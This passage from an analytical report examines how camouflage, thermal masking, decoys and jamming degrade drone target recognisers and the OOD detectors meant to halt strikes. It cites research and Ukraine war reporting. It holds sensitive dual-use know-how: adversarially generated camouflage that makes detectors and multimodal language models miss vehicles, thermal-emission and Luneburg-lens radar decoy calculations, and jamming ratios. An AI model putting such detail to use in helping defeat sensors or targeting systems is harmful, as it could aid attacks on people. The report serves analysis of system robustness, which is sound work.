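Suppose an image set contains three tanks. The detector's most confident "tank" box is right, the next is wrong, the third is right, and the last tank gets no box. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first tank and 2/3 when it finds the second, and it counts as 0 for the tank it misses. The average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3, or about 0.56. Stein and colleagues average this over all classes and over overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, then multiply by 100. AP50 uses only the 0.50 threshold, so it is more lenient.

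Their recogniser learned 15 classes of military vehicle from 360 real photographs without camouflage, 24 per class. The camouflaged test set had 303 photographs from the web, covering only seven of the classes (the CV90, PzH 2000, M1A2, T-90, Leopard 2, M109 and Fennek). Of these, 93 showed foliage, 141 showed netting and 69 showed multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to work in several parts of the spectrum, such as visible light and infrared. For comparison, the team used 190 photographs of the same seven classes without camouflage.

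The recogniser scored 86.6 mAP on the plain vehicles and 56.8 on the camouflaged ones. To improve it, the team used image-editing models to add camouflage to the training photographs. They tried Qwen and Flux with written instructions alone, and a version of Qwen fine-tuned on a few dozen real examples. They also tried a crude alternative, drawing black bars across the photographs. In the table, synthetic images make up a quarter of the training data unless the row gives another share.

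| Training data | Plain | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With Flux edits | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| With Qwen edits | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| With fine-tuned Qwen edits | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| With fine-tuned Qwen edits, 50% synthetic | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

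The best overall result, 69.9, recovers about 44% of the loss. Black bars alone recover about a fifth, so part of the benefit comes from training on half-hidden vehicles. The rest depends on how realistic the edits are. Both editing models could draw plausible branches and nets but not multi-spectral camouflage, which is rare in ordinary picture collections. Their attempts at it lowered the average score for that type, but fourteen real examples were enough to fix this. An army with a handful of photographs of an enemy's new covering may therefore be able to train against it, though the gain on one type came with somewhat lower scores on the others.

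Foliage and netting did the most harm. Stein and colleagues attribute this to the broken-up silhouette, whereas multi-spectral camouflage mostly changes surface texture. The comparison is not quite even, because they found multi-spectral images of only four classes. Two of the classes left out, the PzH 2000 and the M109, are tracked howitzers and may be easy to confuse. The test also did not measure how well a multi-spectral cover hides a vehicle from a thermal camera or radar.

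Most of the pictures were close-ups from ground level in which the vehicle was clearly visible, so Stein and colleagues describe the main difficulty as telling similar vehicles apart rather than finding them. Of the four outcomes, misidentification probably accounted for most of the damage, but mAP can't confirm this because it penalises missed vehicles and wrong labels alike. A drone at a distance would probably miss more vehicles. The study didn't include an OOD detector, so it doesn't show how many of the wrong labels one would have flagged. It used a single recogniser and a small test set. The team chose each model's final version by its score on plain vehicles, which may not be the version that performs best on camouflaged ones.

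### Camouflage designed by computer

A crew cutting branches to hide a truck doesn't know which of the truck's features a recogniser depends on, but software with access to the recogniser can find out by trial and error. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), several of them at Carnegie Mellon University, used this approach in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory.

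Researchers trained an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs. The vehicle had to keep its shape, and its surface had to resemble a reference area, either the immediate surroundings or something typical of the scene, such as trees beside a car park. A chosen recogniser also had to miss the vehicle by classifying it as background.

The tests used aerial photographs of cars in New Zealand and everyday pictures of vehicles, including aircraft and boats. The method lowered AP50 from 86–98, depending on the recogniser and the pictures, to 11–28. Older methods that add faint noise or a printed patch left it above 72 in every case.

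Repainting the vehicles also lowered AP50 by at least 47 points for recognisers that had not been used to design the camouflage. On the aerial pictures, the accuracy of multimodal language models in judging whether a vehicle was present fell from 96% to about 11%. An enemy might therefore design useful camouflage against a freely available recogniser without capturing the one inside the drone.

These results come from edited photographs, and camouflaging a real truck is harder. The software fits a separate pattern to the viewpoint and lighting of each photograph, but a truck needs one pattern that works from every side and throughout the day. If the pattern imitates the immediate surroundings, the crew would have to repaint the truck whenever it moved. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model three-dimensional shape, materials or changes of viewpoint, and can't separate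 a surface's colour from the light falling on it.

In a modest physical test, the researchers 3D-printed models of cars and scenes, projected the patterns onto them, and photographed the result with a smartphone. The recogniser's confidence clearly dropped, which suggests that the effect can persist in photographs, but patterns projected indoors are very different from paint on a muddy vehicle in sunlight. The researchers also asked people which method best matched the reference area, but the answers don't show whether a drone operator would overlook the vehicle.

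### How thermal masking works

Thermal cameras record infrared radiation, which every object gives off. Most work at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, where air absorbs little. *Recent Advances in Graphene Adaptive Thermal Camouflage Devices* gives the power that a surface emits per square metre, over all wavelengths, as

E = εσT⁴

Here T is the surface temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity ε lies between 0 and 1 and measures how readily the surface radiates. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so modest warming adds a lot of it.

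An opaque surface with low emissivity reflects most of the infrared that reaches it, and the camera records emitted and reflected radiation together. *Graphene Based Adaptive Thermal Camouflage* (2018) sets out the balance. For a camera that assumes an emissivity of 1, it becomes

T_a⁴ = εT⁴ + (1 − ε)T_b⁴

where T_a is the temperature that the camera displays and T_b is the temperature of whatever the surface reflects.

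A crew can therefore mask a hot surface by lowering its temperature, T, or its emissivity, ε. Insulation lowers the temperature of the outer face, but the heat builds up inside or leaks out at the edges. A metallic film lowers the emissivity. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024) gives an emissivity of about 0.1 for aluminium and about 0.8 for the surface of a car, and describes stickers of thin aluminium film that cost about 20 cents each and take 13 minutes to make. The stickers don't change the car's temperature, and are meant to mislead recognisers that use infrared images.

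Take a truck bonnet at 47 °C on a clear night, with the ground and trees at 12 °C and the sky at an effective −33 °C. The equation gives these readings:

| Surface | Emissivity | True temperature | It reflects | Camera reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered bonnet | 0.8 | 47 °C | Sky | 35 °C |
| Insulating cover | 0.8 | 17 °C | Sky | 9 °C |
| Aluminium film on top | 0.1 | 47 °C | Sky | −21 °C |
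| Aluminium film on a side that faces trees | 0.1 | 47 °C | Trees | 16 °C |

The uncovered bonnet emits about 476 watts per square metre, and the film only 59. On the side of the truck, the film works well, leaving a difference of four degrees from the background. On top, where a drone would see it, the film reflects the cold sky and looks 33 degrees colder than the ground, a larger contrast than the bare bonnet's 23 degrees. Real readings would differ somewhat because a camera detects only part of the spectrum, but the cold patch would remain.

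In an outdoor test on a clear night, described in *High-temperature infrared camouflage with efficient thermal management*, researchers heated an object to 350 °C beneath insulation and an outer layer that emits little in the infrared camera's band. The outer surface was at 80 °C and the air was at 12 to 13 °C, but the camera read −25 °C.

A cover must also match its background, which warms and cools through the day. *Thermal camouflage based on the phase-changing material GST* lists emissivities of 0.91 for bare soil, 0.95 for grass and 0.98 for shrubs, so a camera shows these surfaces close to their true temperatures. A cover that matches a field at dusk may therefore stand out by dawn. Researchers have built materials that adjust, such as the 2018 graphene device, whose emissivity varies between about 0.3 and 0.8 with an applied voltage. It can make hot surfaces look cold and cold ones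 look hot.

### Thermal cloaks in Ukraine

Soldiers on both sides wear thermal cloaks, and many of the published accounts describe failures. In May 2025, drones of Ukraine's 63rd Mechanised Brigade easily found Russian infantry advancing in such cloaks near Lyman. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s anti-drone cloaks are useless* (2025) explains that the cloaks created cold spots against warmer terrain, as the reflected-sky calculation would predict. Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, a former British Army colonel, said the contrast made the wearers easier to find.

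The quality of the blanket also matters. Trench Art's *Russian Troops' 'Huge-Ass Stupid' Thermal Blankets Backfired* describes a similar loss in Donetsk, where the 59th Assault Brigade struck infantry under cheap blankets. It also cites a company's comparison in which a $400 blanket more or less blended the wearer into the night-time background, while a $4 one showed up as a black square among trees and grass still warm from the day.

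Other accounts are more favourable. According to Militarnyi's *Deceptive defense*, ponchos partly reduced the contrast between the ground and Russian soldiers attacking Ukraine's 60th Mechanized Brigade, but the soldiers remained clearly visible at medium and close range, and movement gave them away completely. An officer of the neighbouring 115th Brigade, however, said that men in these cloaks were very difficult to see. They came in groups of two or three between about four and seven in the morning, and lay down when they heard a drone. In The Blaze's *Thermal shielding*, a spokesman for Brave1 said that Ukraine's own insulating cloak keeps working as long as the wearer moves very slowly, but that running produces more heat than the insulation can hold back. Euromaidan Press' *A Russian soldier dressed as a penguin* later concluded that even poor thermal camouflage was better than none.

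The failures are probably over-represented, because drone units publish videos of the men they find and have none of the men who cross a field unseen. The officer's testimony is therefore valuable, although it is only one person's impression.

Nets and vegetation are both weak against heat sensors. *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness Against Ground-Based Surveillance*, by Vitoul, Ivan and colleagues, describes a Czech field test in which 23 military students looked for mortars, a vehicle and decoys at 150 to 400 metres. A small thermal scope was effective at revealing people and vehicles behind vegetation or camouflage material. Even with ordinary binoculars, students spotted a vehicle hidden at the forest edge.

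All of this evidence concerns people looking at images, and a recogniser could respond quite differently. A cold square reverses the usual contrast and hides the outline of the limbs, so a recogniser that learned to find people as warm shapes on cooler ground might draw no box around something a pilot notices immediately, as with the cardboard box. A partial cover might leave only a warm head visible. Each recogniser would have to be tested to see whether it draws a box around such a fragment and whether the detector then flags it.

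### Several sensors at once

A treatment that works in one band often fails in another. Stripes do little against a thermal camera, and a foil blanket that hides body heat can be conspicuous in daylight. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* that camouflage can't remove a vehicle's reflectance, heat and polarisation cues all at once. Polarisation is the direction in which light waves vibrate, and smooth man-made surfaces alter it differently from leaves.

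They mounted the three types of camera on a drone and gave each its own recogniser. Their software first matches overlapping boxes from two sensors, then uses the third as a check. On camouflaged vehicles that filled about 0.01 to 0.03% of the image, the system reached 82.7 mAP at the 0.50 overlap threshold and took 16 milliseconds per scene. It can still work when only some sensors are available.

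This arrangement could also help with the missing box. If the infrared recogniser finds a vehicle where the others find nothing, a halt trigger could respond to the disagreement without an OOD score from the sensor that missed the vehicle. Wang and colleagues didn't test that use. Their data consist of five categories of camouflaged vehicle collected for the purpose, so the 82.7 measures how well the system recognises the kinds of camouflage it was trained on. A crew that adds a new cover, or runs a heater beside a cold cover, would present it with a kind it wasn't trained on.

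## Decoys that look like real targets

A decoy builder tries to make a false truck look like a typical truck in the training data, whereas disruptive paint makes a real truck look less like one. If the copy is good, the recogniser labels it a truck with high confidence and the OOD detector gives it a low score.

In the earlier two-feature example, training trucks clustered around (6, 2), and the detector flagged inputs with a Mahalanobis score above 6. Suppose a plywood truck in an open field has features (6.2, 2.1). The recogniser labels it "truck" with a probability of 0.98, and its Mahalanobis score is 0.05. It also passes on the other three scores. The real truck half hidden by trees scored 6.9, so a halt trigger would interrupt the attack on the real truck and let the attack on the plywood one go ahead. Crews tend to hide real vehicles and leave decoys where a drone can find them, so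 a detector could easily do worse than chance at telling the two apart.

### How decoys copy a target

A decoy only has to match what the enemy's sensor records. If a drone camera has 1,920 pixels across a 20-degree field of view, each pixel covers about 55 centimetres at a range of 3 kilometres. A launcher 10 metres long is then only about 18 pixels long, so painted plywood can pass for steel.

Ukraine's false Patriot air defence batteries depend on the enemy seeing them in poor detail. In a Modern War Institute article, US air defence officers Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison explain that both sides use cheap reconnaissance drones with low-resolution video, because air defences threaten the better drones and electronic warfare limits what they can transmit. Painted wood, metal and parts of broken equipment look real enough from the height where these drones fly. Inflatables are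 easier to move. Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield* profiles Viktor Talanov, who once designed bouncy castles and now makes inflatable rocket launchers and Abrams tanks. Crews can set up most of them in minutes.

Talanov also builds a heat source into his decoys, which takes little power. A two-square-metre panel that imitates the 47 °C truck bonnet from the thermal masking example loses about 650 watts by radiation, and somewhat more to the wind, so a heater of one or two kilowatts would probably be enough. The Chinese manufacturer Gauss advertises decoys that mimic heat and radio-frequency signatures, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026). Gauss's catalogue also includes inflatable hangars and shelters that give off heat as if real equipment stood inside, so nobody has to build a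 copy of a vehicle.

Radar is easier to fool than a camera if it shows a drone as a single point, because the decoy then only has to roughly match the real drone's speed, height and echo strength. Russia's foam Gerbera and wooden Parodiya drones imitate the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds as the Geran. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, says that both decoys carry a Luneburg lens, which makes their echo close enough to an armed Shahed's for defenders to treat them as a threat.

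A Luneburg lens is a ball in which radio waves travel slowest at the centre. At a distance r from the centre of a ball of radius R, the refractive index is

n = √(2 − (r/R)²)

This bends an incoming beam so that it meets at one point on the far side, where a metal coating sends it back towards the radar. Engineers express the strength of an echo as a radar cross-section, which for an ideal lens is

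σ = 4π³R⁴/λ²

where λ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a ball 10 centimetres across has a radar cross-section of about 0.9 square metres. Doubling the diameter multiplies this by sixteen, so a fairly small ball can make a foam drone look much larger.

Decoys can copy radio signals almost exactly by recording them. Ukraine's Mockingbird system captures signals from up to 100 kilometres away and replays them to draw fire away from real equipment (Jutarnji list, *Ukrajinci razvili ‘Pticu rugalicu‘, Rusima bi mogla napraviti ozbiljnu štetu*, 2026).

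People make decoys behave like real targets. Alexander and Burlison write that a team stays near each decoy Patriot, moves its radar and launchers around, and tends to it after a strike. Real Patriot units in Ukraine also transmit as little as possible, which makes them more like the decoys, so a silent decoy does not stand out.

### Who was fooled

Published cases give good evidence that decoys deceive people, but very little evidence about algorithms. On 26 January 2026 a drone flown by Rubicon, a Russian drone unit, hit what appeared to be an F-16 at Kanatove airfield in central Ukraine, about 200 kilometres from the front. SOFX's *Russia's Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield* (2026) reports that analysts soon noticed drooping wings and air intakes of the wrong shape. Rubicon called the aircraft a mock-up when it posted the video, though it said Ukraine used it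 to train technicians. Russia used up a drone on the mock-up, but Rubicon may have known what it was before the strike. There is no report that a recogniser chose the target.

The false Patriots have probably fooled people more than once. Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year, yet Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using them. Alexander and Burlison, who point out the mismatch, credit the decoys, although the officials could also have exaggerated. Forces News describes a Russian video of a drone homing in on a rocket launcher that was one of Talanov's inflatables, which presumably fooled the drone's operators.

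Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (2 December 2026) reported that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade had found a Kozerog launcher in plain view at a Russian position and recognised it as a dummy. According to the brigade, Russian troops put such dummies near well-hidden working weapons. When a Russian gun fires, Ukrainian drone operators searching for it may find the dummy first and stop looking. The brigade's spokesperson also described a damaged tank that Russian troops had made up to look like the one that had just fired, while the working tank sat in a shelter nearby. The damaged tank seems to have drawn some attention before anyone found the working one. Both decoys were meant to deceive human operators.

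The Chinese-made inflatables drew wider attention in November 2026, when journalists from The Telegraph found them for sale on Chinese and Russian websites, some of the aircraft for a few hundred dollars. Brüggmann (2026) reported in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* that China was supplying Russia with more and more of the inflatables to lure Ukrainian drones. Militarnyi's account describes the trade and the decoys' purpose but no particular strike, so it isn't evidence that they have fooled a person or an algorithm. Gauss's claims about heat and radio signatures are advertising.

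The mannequins are the only decoys here that anyone has suggested were meant to fool an algorithm. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) shows improvised positions along roads in occupied territory, where dummies in military gear stand in for the teams that shoot down drones. Analysts at the Telegram channel Exilenova+, which published the footage, thought they were probably meant to counter drones that find and attack targets on their own. Their guess about the intention is plausible, since a recogniser that works on single frames can't tell that a figure never moves, but nobody has reported a drone attacking a mannequin.

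Maurin served at a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk, where in January 2025 he made a fake radio call and watched two Russian soldiers come out of a bunker in response. He then founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, so he would gain if armies believed that decoys defeat AI. Yet he writes that he observed only a human reaction, and that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". He expects a decoy either to create a false picture or to use up analysts' attention and computing capacity before the system rejects it, but he calls both effects hypotheses.

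### The limit on any detector

It's possible to say what a decoy could do to a detector without waiting for a field report, because there is a mathematical limit that depends only on how similar the two objects look. Let p(x) be the probability density of sensor data from real targets, and q(x) the density of data from decoys. A detector that sees only x flags some region A of possible inputs. Its detection rate D is the share of decoys that fall in A, and its false alarm rate F is the share of real targets that do. The difference is

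D − F = ∫_A (q(x) − p(x)) dx

This is largest when A contains exactly the inputs that are more common among decoys than among real targets, where q(x) is greater than p(x). Any other input in A would subtract from the total. The largest value is called the total variation distance between the two distributions:

D − F ≤ TV(p, q) = ½ ∫ |q(x) − p(x)| dx

Both densities integrate to one, so the total amount by which q exceeds p equals the total amount by which it falls short. The integral counts both, so we multiply it by one half. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

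Suppose that images of launchers and decoys come in four kinds, and that the sensor can't distinguish images within a kind any further.

| What the image shows | Real launchers | Decoys | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear outline, warm engine | 50% | 46% | −4 points |
| Clear outline, cold engine | 30% | 32% | +2 points |
| Vehicle partly covered | 18% | 17% | −1 point |
| Visible flaw, such as a sagging tube | 2% | 5% | +3 points |

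The positive differences add up to 5 points, so the total variation distance is 0.05. A detector that flags the second and fourth kinds reaches this 5-point limit, but it catches only 37% of decoys and stops 32% of attacks on real launchers. One that flags only visible flaws catches 5% of decoys and stops 2% of those attacks. To catch 95% of decoys, any detector would have to flag at least 90% of real launchers. For a total variation distance δ, AUROC can't exceed ½ + δ − δ²/2, which is about 0.55 here.

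The limit applies to every method, including one trained on thousands of captured decoys. An OOD detector will usually perform well below this limit because its designers had only ordinary images to work with. If the detector uses the recogniser's features instead of the full image, the limit may be even lower, because features can overlap even when the images differ, as they did for Li and colleagues' dogs and cats.

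Maurin expects that a decoy may work when it is first used, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will then label it as a known fake. This should be true of a decoy with flaws the sensor can pick up. The decoy F-16 at Kanatove had square-cut intakes, which a recogniser could learn to look for if its images were sharp enough. But training can only bring a detector closer to the best performance the sensor's data allow, not beyond it.

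SOFX also notes that Ukraine has a significant number of real F-16s that can no longer fly. They serve as training airframes but could work as decoys. In camera images, one parked on an airfield could be almost indistinguishable from a jet that is ready for take-off. Civilian and military pickups of the same model present the same problem, and a wrong label there could get people killed as well as waste a missile.

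### What a "launcher" label is worth

Decoys can make most of a recogniser's target labels wrong without lowering its accuracy on the vehicles it learned. Suppose a sector contains 10 real launchers and 200 trucks. The recogniser labels 90% of the launchers correctly and mistakes 1% of the trucks for launchers, so it produces 11 "launcher" labels, of which 9 (82%) are right. The enemy then sets up 30 decoys, and the recogniser labels 90% of them "launcher" too. It now produces 38 "launcher" labels, of which the same 9 (24%) are right.

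| Object | Number | Labelled "launcher" |
|---|---|---|
| Real launchers | 10 | 9 |
| Decoys | 30 | 27 |
| Trucks | 200 | 2 |

Nine of the 38 labels, or 24%, are now correct. The recogniser still finds 90% of the launchers and still mistakes 1% of the trucks for launchers. An army that fires one missile at each label now needs 38 missiles to target nine launchers, up from eleven missiles before.

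Leaving out the trucks, Bayes' rule gives the value of a label as

P(real | "launcher") = a / (a + kb)

where a is the share of real launchers that get the label, b is the share of decoys that get it, and k is the number of decoys per real launcher. With a and b both at 0.9 and k at 3, the answer is one quarter. Worse decoys would still be useful. If they fooled the recogniser only half as often, with b at 0.45, the label would be right 40% of the time, so most strikes would still hit decoys.

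Adding the detector that flags visible flaws raises the share of correct labels only from 23.7% to 24.2%, because it removes 5% of the 27 decoys and 2% of the nine launchers.

Whether this is concept shift or prior shift depends on how the classes are defined. If the classes are "real launcher" and "anything else", it is concept shift, because the same image used to show a real launcher almost every time and now shows one about a quarter of the time. If decoys are a separate class, and a few were present when the engineers tested the system, it is prior shift, because only their number has changed. An OOD detector misses both, but someone who counts the reported targets has a better chance of noticing. For example, thirty-eight launchers are suspicious in a sector where intelligence expects ten, and Russia's Patriot claims exceeded the number Ukraine was known to have received.

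### Decoy drones

Published figures on Russian drone raids show the size of this kind of shift. In November 2024 the Associated Press's *Operation False Target* reported that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones sent against Ukraine, and that one factory was making about 40 decoys and ten armed drones a day. By October 2025 the Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, put decoys at about 40%, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counted 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the rest, about 40%, were decoys. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, estimated 38% for the same month.

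Estimates for 2026 vary more. Figures in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* imply that at most 34% of the drones launched in April were decoys, while Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* gives 35 to 40% for large raids. The latest count suggests that the share of decoys has fallen sharply. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) puts the November total at 6,421 drones, about 44% of them jet-powered attack drones. The rest were propeller-driven attack drones and decoys. The number of decoys is unknown, but Owl Insight judges that it was very probably low.

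If that is right, the chance that a Shahed-like blip carried a warhead rose from less than half in late 2024 to about 60% a year later, and was probably much higher by November 2026. Ihnat told the Associated Press in 2024 that each drone was "just a point on the radar", with a speed, a direction and an altitude. Neither the operators nor their equipment could pick out the decoys, and a detector given the same radar data would have had no change to flag over that period.

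The mix can also change from one day to the next. In Ukrinform's *Росія запускає до 200 ударних дронів щоночі та понад 100 вдень* (2026), Ihnat said that jet-powered drones make up as much as 95% of the total on some days, while on others up to 90% are classic Shaheds. Russia chooses according to the target, the weather and how quickly it wants to strike. An estimate based on last month's average could therefore be badly wrong on any given day.

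An enemy can also arm a design it previously used as a decoy. Rushton (2026), in *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*, describes the Gerbera-2, an enlarged version of the foam decoy that carries a 25-kilogram warhead up to 1,200 kilometres, according to Ukraine's military intelligence agency. A defender who had learned to ignore Gerberas would now let some armed drones through. The new version is larger, with a 3-metre wingspan, so a good enough sensor could in principle tell the two apart.

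Air defenders can partly avoid the problem of identifying decoys by shooting at everything, provided each shot is cheap. Shooting makes sense if the chance that a drone is armed, multiplied by the damage it would do, exceeds the cost of the interceptor. At a 60% chance, a million-dollar missile is worth firing only to prevent damage of about $1.7 million or more. For Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone, which Maurin prices at $2,500, the threshold is about $4,200, so the defender hardly needs to know which drones are decoys.

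### What a closer look costs

The total variation limit applies to a particular set of measurements, and a further measurement can raise it. Adding a new measurement z, such as a second image from a lower altitude, to x never reduces the total variation distance between real targets and decoys. Suppose a close pass reveals a flaw in 80% of the decoys from the example and wrongly indicates one in 2% of the real launchers. The limit then rises from 0.05 to at least 0.78, the difference between those two rates.

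Applying the close pass to the 38 "launcher" labels would reject about 22 of the 27 decoys and hardly any real launchers. If it also rejected the two trucks, about 62% of the remaining labels would be right, up from 24%. But this would take 38 close passes within range of enemy air defences, and real launchers can drive off in the meantime. If a third of them did, the army would hit fewer than six launchers instead of a possible nine, and only 52% of its labels would be right, because the decoys would still be there.

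A decoy can serve the enemy's purpose just by causing delay. Alexander and Burlison accept that a closer look sometimes exposes a decoy, but by then the decoy has held up the attack, and the real unit has had time to fire or move. Forces News reports that decoys can be useful even when a drone operator recognises one, because the operator may then doubt the next target. Militarnyi similarly reports that the inflatables force Ukraine to verify targets again before it uses scarce precision weapons.

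Watching for movement also makes decoys more expensive for the enemy. An inflatable that lies in a field for a week is cheap, but one that moves every night needs a crew, which has to work at a place meant to attract bombs. Heaters need fuel. Forces News suggests that smoke machines could imitate exhaust fumes and that transmitters could send false signals, which would add to the expense. A system that checks all of these cues may not defeat the best decoys, but it could make them too expensive to use in large numbers. In the Bayes example, cutting the decoys from three per launcher to one doubles the probability that an object labelled a launcher is real, from 25% to 50%.

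Context can help too. The 42nd Brigade's spokesperson said that real firing positions are often close to the dummies, so operators who recognise a dummy know where to search. But an enemy can also exploit context, as the Russian crew did when it used a shot that had just come from the area to make the damaged tank a convincing decoy.

A Ukrainian sharpshooter told the Associated Press that his unit couldn't tell an armed drone from a decoy in the air, because the difference was inside, and found out which it was only after shooting it down. Russia has since fitted some Shaheds with mock-ups of R-60 air-to-air missiles. In Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said that the aim is to intimidate pilots and draw interceptor crews towards those drones, and that Ukraine needs a way to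 tell the fake missiles from real ones.

To help against good decoys, a halt trigger would need information from outside the image, such as an estimate of how many decoys the enemy has placed in the area. The halt would also have to lead to a new measurement, like a pass from another angle or a reading from another sensor, not just a replay of the same video for the operator.

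## Electronic warfare and the pace of adaptation

A halt trigger needs a working link to reach a human, and radio links are a main target of electronic warfare, the fight for control of the radio spectrum. Jamming means transmitting noise or competing signals so that a receiver can't recover the real one. Spoofing means transmitting a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. Both can change what a drone's software receives and whether anyone can respond to a flag, even though a truck or a decoy looks the same as before.

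### What jamming and spoofing change

In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" compares jamming to music. A powerful loudspeaker can drown out a rapper, but a second rapper at the same speed also makes the words hard to follow. Depending on their programming, some jammed drones fly on, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. By switching the jammer on and off, Secret's unit can keep the second kind circling until it runs out of fuel. For a time, the unit also sent drones a fake command to reconnect to their operators. The drones dropped their links, failed to reconnect and fell.

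Distance largely determines which link fails. In open air a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so with similar antennas the ratio of jamming to wanted signal at a receiver is

J/S = (P_j / P_s) × (d_s / d_j)²

where P_j and P_s are the powers of the jammer and the wanted transmitter, and d_j and d_s are their distances from the receiver. Suppose a 10-watt jammer on a truck is 300 metres from a drone, and the operator's 1-watt transmitter is 10 kilometres away. At the drone, the jamming is about 11,000 times as strong as the operator's commands. The drone's video goes the other way, to a receiver about 10 kilometres from both the drone and the jammer, where the jamming is only about ten times as strong. If the video uses a different frequency, the operator may still receive it, see a flag on the screen and be unable to answer it.

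Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the US think tank CSIS. A drone at 100 km/h crosses 300 metres in about eleven seconds. The designer has to decide in advance whether the drone continues or breaks off if its detector raises a flag in that time. The jammer protects the target if the drone breaks off, but the halt trigger has no effect if the drone is set to continue.

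An OOD detector that works on images can respond to very little of this.

| Effect | What the learned system receives | Can an image-based detector see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded video | Noise, frozen blocks or missing frames, if the recogniser runs on the ground | Often |
| Wrong position | Normal images from the wrong place | No |
| Lost link | Normal images on the drone, none on the ground | No |
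| Unfamiliar radio signal | A new waveform, if the model classifies signals | No, though a detector for signals might |

Degraded video affects a recogniser only if the images reach it over a radio link. A recogniser on the drone takes its images straight from the camera, so jamming doesn't affect them. If the recogniser is on the ground, a detector would probably flag a badly broken picture, but mild interference could also raise the detector's score for a truck that the recogniser still labels correctly.

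Spoofing a drone's position is harder to detect. The drone might be 5 kilometres from where its software places it, above a road full of ordinary trucks, and every OOD score would be normal. It could even leave the area its commander approved while its own records still placed it inside. Comparing data from different sources can reveal the error. Armada International's *Clear Channels* describes software that moves video to a free channel when an enemy jams the first, and discards position data when it disagrees with data from another channel. This check fails if both sources are wrong in the same way, so matching camera images of the ground against a stored map is a useful third source.

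Distribution shift also affects models that classify radio signals. Most drones in Ukraine use open-source control software, and Russian developers have modified it to resist jamming, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *How software modifications affects drone warfare*. A classifier trained on the standard signals may miss or mislabel the modified ones. New signals are also easy to make. A paper reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025) explains that engineers can reprogram one radio for many tasks, and that algorithms can mass-produce jamming signals tailored to particular targets. Secret expects his soldiers to identify unfamiliar signals themselves and try out responses.

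### From jammed shells to machine vision

Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS, is the best-known example of a weapon made less effective by Russian jamming. Ukrainian crews hit their targets with it more than 50% of the time in early 2023 and less than 10% within months, according to a confidential assessment summarised in TurDef's *U.S. weapons lose effectiveness against Russian jamming*. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, described a steeper fall to Congress in March 2024, from 70% to 6% in six weeks, according to Isegoria's *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024). In both accounts, the shell lost more than four-fifths of its effectiveness. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that Kyiv had stopped using some types of Western munition as a result. Leaked US documents suggested that jamming was also affecting American guided bombs,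 according to *Jamming JDAM*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute.

Drones had the same trouble with their control links. The X2, made by the US company Skydio, used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming cut its communications and range in 2022. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between then and 2024 while developing a replacement that resists jamming and can navigate without GPS. Other makers also turned to drones that can change frequency. CSIS describes the German-designed Vector, which looks for a free frequency when an enemy jams the one in use, and the American V-BAT, which flew successfully among seven powerful jammers at a Ukrainian test range in 2024.

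Fibre-optic control replaces the radio link with a thin cable that the drone unreels as it flies. The cable carries video to the operator and commands to the drone. Russia was the first to use it on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through live video, according to the policy brief *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025). Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that by September 2026 fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. A halt trigger works well over a cable because, unless the cable breaks, the operator can see clear video and answer a flag until impact. The drone can fly only as far as the cable reaches.

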